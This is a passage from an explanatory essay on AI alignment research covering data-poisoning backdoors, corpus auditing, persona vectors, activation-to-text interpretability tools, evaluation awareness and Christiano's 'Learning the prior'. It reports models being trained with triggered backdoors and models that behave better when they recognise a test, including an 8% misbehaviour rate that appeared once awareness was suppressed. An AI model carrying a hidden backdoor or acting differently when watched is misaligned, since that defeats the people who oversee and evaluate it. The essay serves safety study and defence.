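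The same held in fine-tuning. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. The number of planted examples this took changed little when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Alignment data are therefore no safer from tampering than a pretraining corpus, even though they are smaller.

These backdoors were simple, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors learned in pretraining survive post-training. In a related experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that switched the model from English to German. Teaching a model a habit of misusing passwords might also take far more than 250 documents.

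Still, the result is bad news for anyone who audits a corpus by reading a random sample. If the sample contains a share *s* of the collection, the chance that it misses all 250 planted documents is about

(1 − *s*)²⁵⁰,

which falls to 5% when *s* is about 1.2%. The required share is the same for a collection of any size, so the work grows with the collection. For OLMo 2 it comes to this, at one minute per document and 2,000 working hours a year:

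| Training stage | Documents | Sample with a 95% chance of including a planted one | Reading time for one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 3.08 billion | 37 million | about 300 years |
| Midtraining | 81 million | 960,000 | about 8 years |
| Post-training | 1.7 million | 20,000 | about 8 weeks |

The reader would also have to recognize the planted document. A program can scan the whole corpus for gibberish much faster, but someone has to specify what it looks for, and an attacker with a subtler aim could plant documents that look ordinary.

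Sampling works far better for common themes. A random sample of 10,000 documents is enough to estimate, to within about one percentage point, what share of a corpus portrays AI as a villain, even if the corpus contains three billion documents. But a disposition may depend on something much rarer. In the earlier illustration, about 22,000 documents taught the agent to ask for permission, and a random sample of 10,000 from the OLMo 2 corpus would have a 93% chance of containing none of them.

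A developer can read an entire alignment dataset, at least with the help of a language model, and may still miss what it will teach. Examples include the datasets of Ye and colleagues and the numbers that transmit a preference for cats. The missing information is in the model that will be trained on the data.

### A direction for a trait

Chen and colleagues proposed a way to use that information in 2025, which they called persona vectors. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how to extract one:

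1. A language model receives the name and description of a trait, such as excessive flattery. It writes pairs of instructions, one to bring the trait out and one to suppress it.
2. The model under study answers questions under both kinds of instruction.
3. For each answer, the researchers average the activations at one layer over all the tokens. They then subtract the mean for the answers without the trait from the mean for the answers with it.

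The result is a direction *v* in activation space. A developer can use it to steer the model, or to monitor the model without changing it. The projection of the activations onto *v* at the last token of a prompt predicts how strongly the answer will show the trait, so a monitor can give a warning before the model starts to answer.

The same vector can screen training data before anyone trains on them. Let *x* be a prompt, *y* the answer in the training data and *y′* the answer that the model would give by itself. In the notation of Kowal and colleagues, the score is

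*v* · [*a*(*x*, *y*) − *a*(*x*, *y′*)],

where *a* stands for the activations at the chosen layer. Suppose, with invented figures, that *v* measures rudeness. One training answer has a value of 3 along *v*, but the model's own answer already has 2.8, so the example has little to teach. Another has a value of only 1, which a reader might find merely brisk, but the model's own answer has −2. The second example pushes the model much harder towards rudeness. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the method catches examples that get past ordinary content filters.

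The most useful way to inspect explicit examples is to compare them with what the model would have done anyway. This is fast enough for alignment data. Kowal and colleagues needed 142 seconds to score 1,000 examples this way. At that speed, scoring OLMo 2's post-training data would take less than three days, but scoring its pretraining corpus would take nearly 14 years. A web page also has no prompt for the model to answer, so the comparison would have to be adapted for pretraining data.

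### Looking for the prior early

Researchers can use persona vectors to learn something about the prior itself. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) extracted them from 17 checkpoints saved during the pretraining of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. Since a base model doesn't follow instructions the way an assistant does, they described a character called Alex, who means harm, and had the model continue a story in which Alex finds a neighbour's wallet. They did the same for flattery, rudeness and humour.

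Usable vectors appeared after only 0.22% of pretraining. They may have existed earlier, since the method can't work until the model writes coherent text. The vector for evil reached its full effect after about 12 billion tokens, while the one for humour barely worked at the end of pretraining.

Vectors from early in pretraining could still steer the fully post-trained assistant. The researchers' conclusion that pretraining sets the persona and post-training "only tunes its volume" is a little strong, because the earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining. Unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would have a similarity very close to 0, so something persisted, but it changed a great deal. The study covered only four traits, though the results were similar for a second model, Apertus-8B.

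A developer can therefore measure part of the pretraining prior before post-training begins, and the measurement remains relevant afterwards. But it mostly measures an ability, since any model trained on enough novels can probably represent an evil character. Finding the direction, or adding it artificially, doesn't show whether the agent's activations will shift along it when it reads Dana's message. To learn that, the developer would have to measure the model in Dana's situation. They would also have to choose a trait in advance, and it's unclear which one, since someone who borrows a colleague's password to finish a report is not evil.

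### Activations put into words

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a newer tool that does not require anyone to name a trait. It starts with two copies of the model being studied. The first learns to turn an activation into a short text, and the second learns to turn that text back into an activation. Reinforcement learning rewards the pair when the reconstructed activation is close to the original, so the text has to carry information about that activation.

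This training doesn't reward the descriptions for being readable or true, but in the three Claude models the researchers studied, they seemed plausible and became more informative as training went on. For example, they showed that a model had inferred a user's occupation from context. The researchers also gave the tool to AI agents that had to find out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. These agents did better than agents without the tool, and could succeed even without access to the model's training data.

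That is encouraging for implicit coverage, because it shows that someone can sometimes discover a bad disposition without finding the text that caused it. However, the researchers knew there was something to find, whereas a developer doesn't know this. Also, because the reward depends only on the reconstruction, a description could score well while getting some details wrong.

Anthropic's interpretability team has moved towards tools of this kind. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) explained that the team had long aimed to fully understand how networks work and now puts more effort into research that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Full understanding has proved difficult. Translating activations into text has gone better, and Anthropic bases some of its production monitors on it, but the team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be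 the primary line of defence.

A model's written reasoning may be becoming a poorer guide to what the model computes, so the need for other ways to inspect the model is growing. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

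Some researchers are more hopeful about full understanding. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata writes that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Many people had thought that networks pack unrelated concepts together and must be untangled before they can be studied, for instance with a sparse autoencoder. They based this on cases like a well-known neuron in an early image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata blames flaws in that model's architecture and weak tools. With ordinary design improvements and the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer become easy to interpret. Cammarata presents the whole argument as a working hypothesis.

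If this is right, developers could inspect the learned state far better than most of them have assumed. But they would still have to infer the agent's behavior from its neurons. Knowing that one neuron responds to passwords and another to permission isn't enough to predict what the agent will do when both are active and the report is due.

### Tests that look like tests

A behavioural test avoids that difficulty by recording what the model does. For situations the training examples explicitly cover, testers can hold back some of the training conversations and test the model on them. These conversations come from the same source as the rest of the training data, so the guarantees of learning theory apply. For situations the examples don't cover, there are no conversations to hold back, so testers have to invent the cases.

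The testers could instead draw tasks at random from the agent's real work. If they check 3,000 tasks and find no misuse of anyone's access, they can be 95% confident that the rate of misuse is below 0.1%. But if customers give the agent a million tasks a day, there could still be almost 1,000 misuses a day. To lower the limit to one in a million, the testers would have to check about three million tasks. These estimates also assume that next month's work resembles this month's.

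More tests do reduce that kind of uncertainty, but they do not help when the model behaves differently because it recognizes a test. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognizing evaluations. Lindsey's team found a direction in its activations that corresponded to this awareness, and when they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%.

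A small calculation shows how misleading a score can be. If a model recognizes a share *q* of the tests, and misbehaves at rate *m*₁ when it does and *m*₂ when it doesn't, the testers will observe

*q* × *m*₁ + (1 − *q*) × *m*₂.

With *q* = 95%, *m*₁ = 0 and *m*₂ = 8%, they observe a rate of 0.4%, which is a twentieth of *m*₂, the rate they want to know. Running the tests a thousand more times would only make the estimate of 0.4% more precise.

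The 8% figure isn't exact either. Subtracting the direction only partly removed the model's awareness, so the rate without any awareness could be higher. The subtraction may also have disrupted other parts of the network, in which case the rate could be lower. Anthropic had also trained Sonnet 4.5 on near-copies of its blackmail test, which may have taught the model what such tests look like.

A model may recognize a test without showing it in its output. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, their tool found cases in which the activations represented the situation as an evaluation, although the model had written nothing to suggest it. Invented scenarios about cases the training examples don't cover are especially prone to this problem, since a found password or a convenient affair can easily look staged. Monitoring real use avoids the problem but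 finds a failure only after it has happened, and the false murder tip took two months to find.

### A prior written in words

All these methods try to inspect the existing prior. In *Learning the prior* (2020), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano suggested replacing it with something people can read.

Let *D* be a set of questions with known answers and *D\** a set of new questions. In Christiano's example, *D* contains forecasts from past years and *D\** contains questions about the years to come. The usual method fits a network to *D* and applies it to *D\**. The network then brings its own preferences, perhaps for small parameters or for whatever solution the training finds most easily, and these have little to do with what a sensible person would believe after studying *D*. Christiano approaches the alternative in stages:

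1. If both sets are small, a person studies *D* and answers the questions in *D\**. No network is necessary.
2. If only *D\** is large, the person answers a random sample of it and a network learns to imitate those answers. The network has to deal only with more questions of the same kind. The step from old questions to new ones comes from the person.
3. If *D* is also too large to read, a search looks for a text *Z*, a few pages of facts, rules of thumb and estimates, that would help a person to predict the answers in *D*. People judge how plausible *Z* is and what it implies for one question at a time, and a network *f* learns to imitate their predictions.
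4. People take the best text, *Z\**, as given and answer a sample of *D\** with its help. The network imitates them as before.

The best text is the one that maximizes

log Prior(*Z*) + Σ log *f*(*y* | *x*, *Z*),

where the sum runs over all questions *x* and answers *y* in *D*, and Prior(*Z*) is the probability that people give to *Z* before seeing the data.

For the office agent, let *D* be the chats with refusals, and let the two candidate texts be "An account's owner decides who may use it" and "Assistants refuse when a message contains the word 'password'". Suppose the password text predicts the chats slightly better, with a total log-probability of −98 against −100 for the owner text. People find the owner text fairly plausible and give it a prior of 0.2, but give the password text only 0.001. Adding the logarithms of these priors, −1.6 and −6.9, brings the totals to −101.6 for the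 owner text and −104.9 for the password text, so the owner text scores higher. Human judgement has taken the place of the inductive bias in choosing between the texts. A person can now point to the sentence that decides Dana's case, so the coverage has become explicit.

#### Why nobody trains models this way

Christiano expected serious difficulties. Finding *Z\** might be much harder than training a network in the usual way. The forecasts would also be only as good as those of a person with a few pages of notes, and a company would have little reason to use them if an ordinary network did better.

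*Z* might have to be as long as a library to do better. Christiano suggested that two models could then debate what *Z* implies for a question, each quoting short passages to a human judge, while another model produced whichever parts of the text they needed. The judge would never read most of *Z*, so although the prior would be readable in principle, people would depend on the debate to bring out the passages that matter.

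Christiano later became more doubtful in the comments below the post. He thought that to compete with a network, *Z* would apparently have to look "quite a lot like the weights of a neural network", and that the proposal might only restate the original problem. This concern resembles the objection that generalization merely moves the work. If the text must contain everything the network knows, writing it in words doesn't make it short enough to check.

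Other readers described problems that would stay hidden even if the method worked. One noted that two networks with different architectures, trained on the same human answers, would almost certainly disagree on some inputs, so a bias from the architecture would remain. Another, Daniel Kokotajlo, described a network that trains on *N* answers and then gives 10*N* more. If each answer has a 1/(10*N*) chance of being catastrophic, there is a 90% chance that none appears in training and a 63% chance that at least one appears in use. Christiano agreed that the method ensures good answers only on average, and that rare failures need a separate remedy.

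A later essay on "imitative generalization", which BlueDot Impact offers as a podcast episode, presents a simplified version of the idea and the open questions about making it work. Geoffrey Irving raised further issues in the post "Learning the smooth prior". *notes on learning the prior*, which aims to explain those issues, presents the idea as an instructive exercise and not as a complete plan for alignment. Nobody appears to have trained a large model this way.

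The closest current practice to Christiano's proposal is midtraining on a written specification. People can read, debate and correct the documents, but the documents only influence the prior, whereas Christiano wanted every prediction to depend on the text. In the experiment with the trading voyages, the model kept endorsing its charter after a few contrary examples taught it to choose by cost, so a developer who inspected only the charter would usually have predicted the wrong crew.
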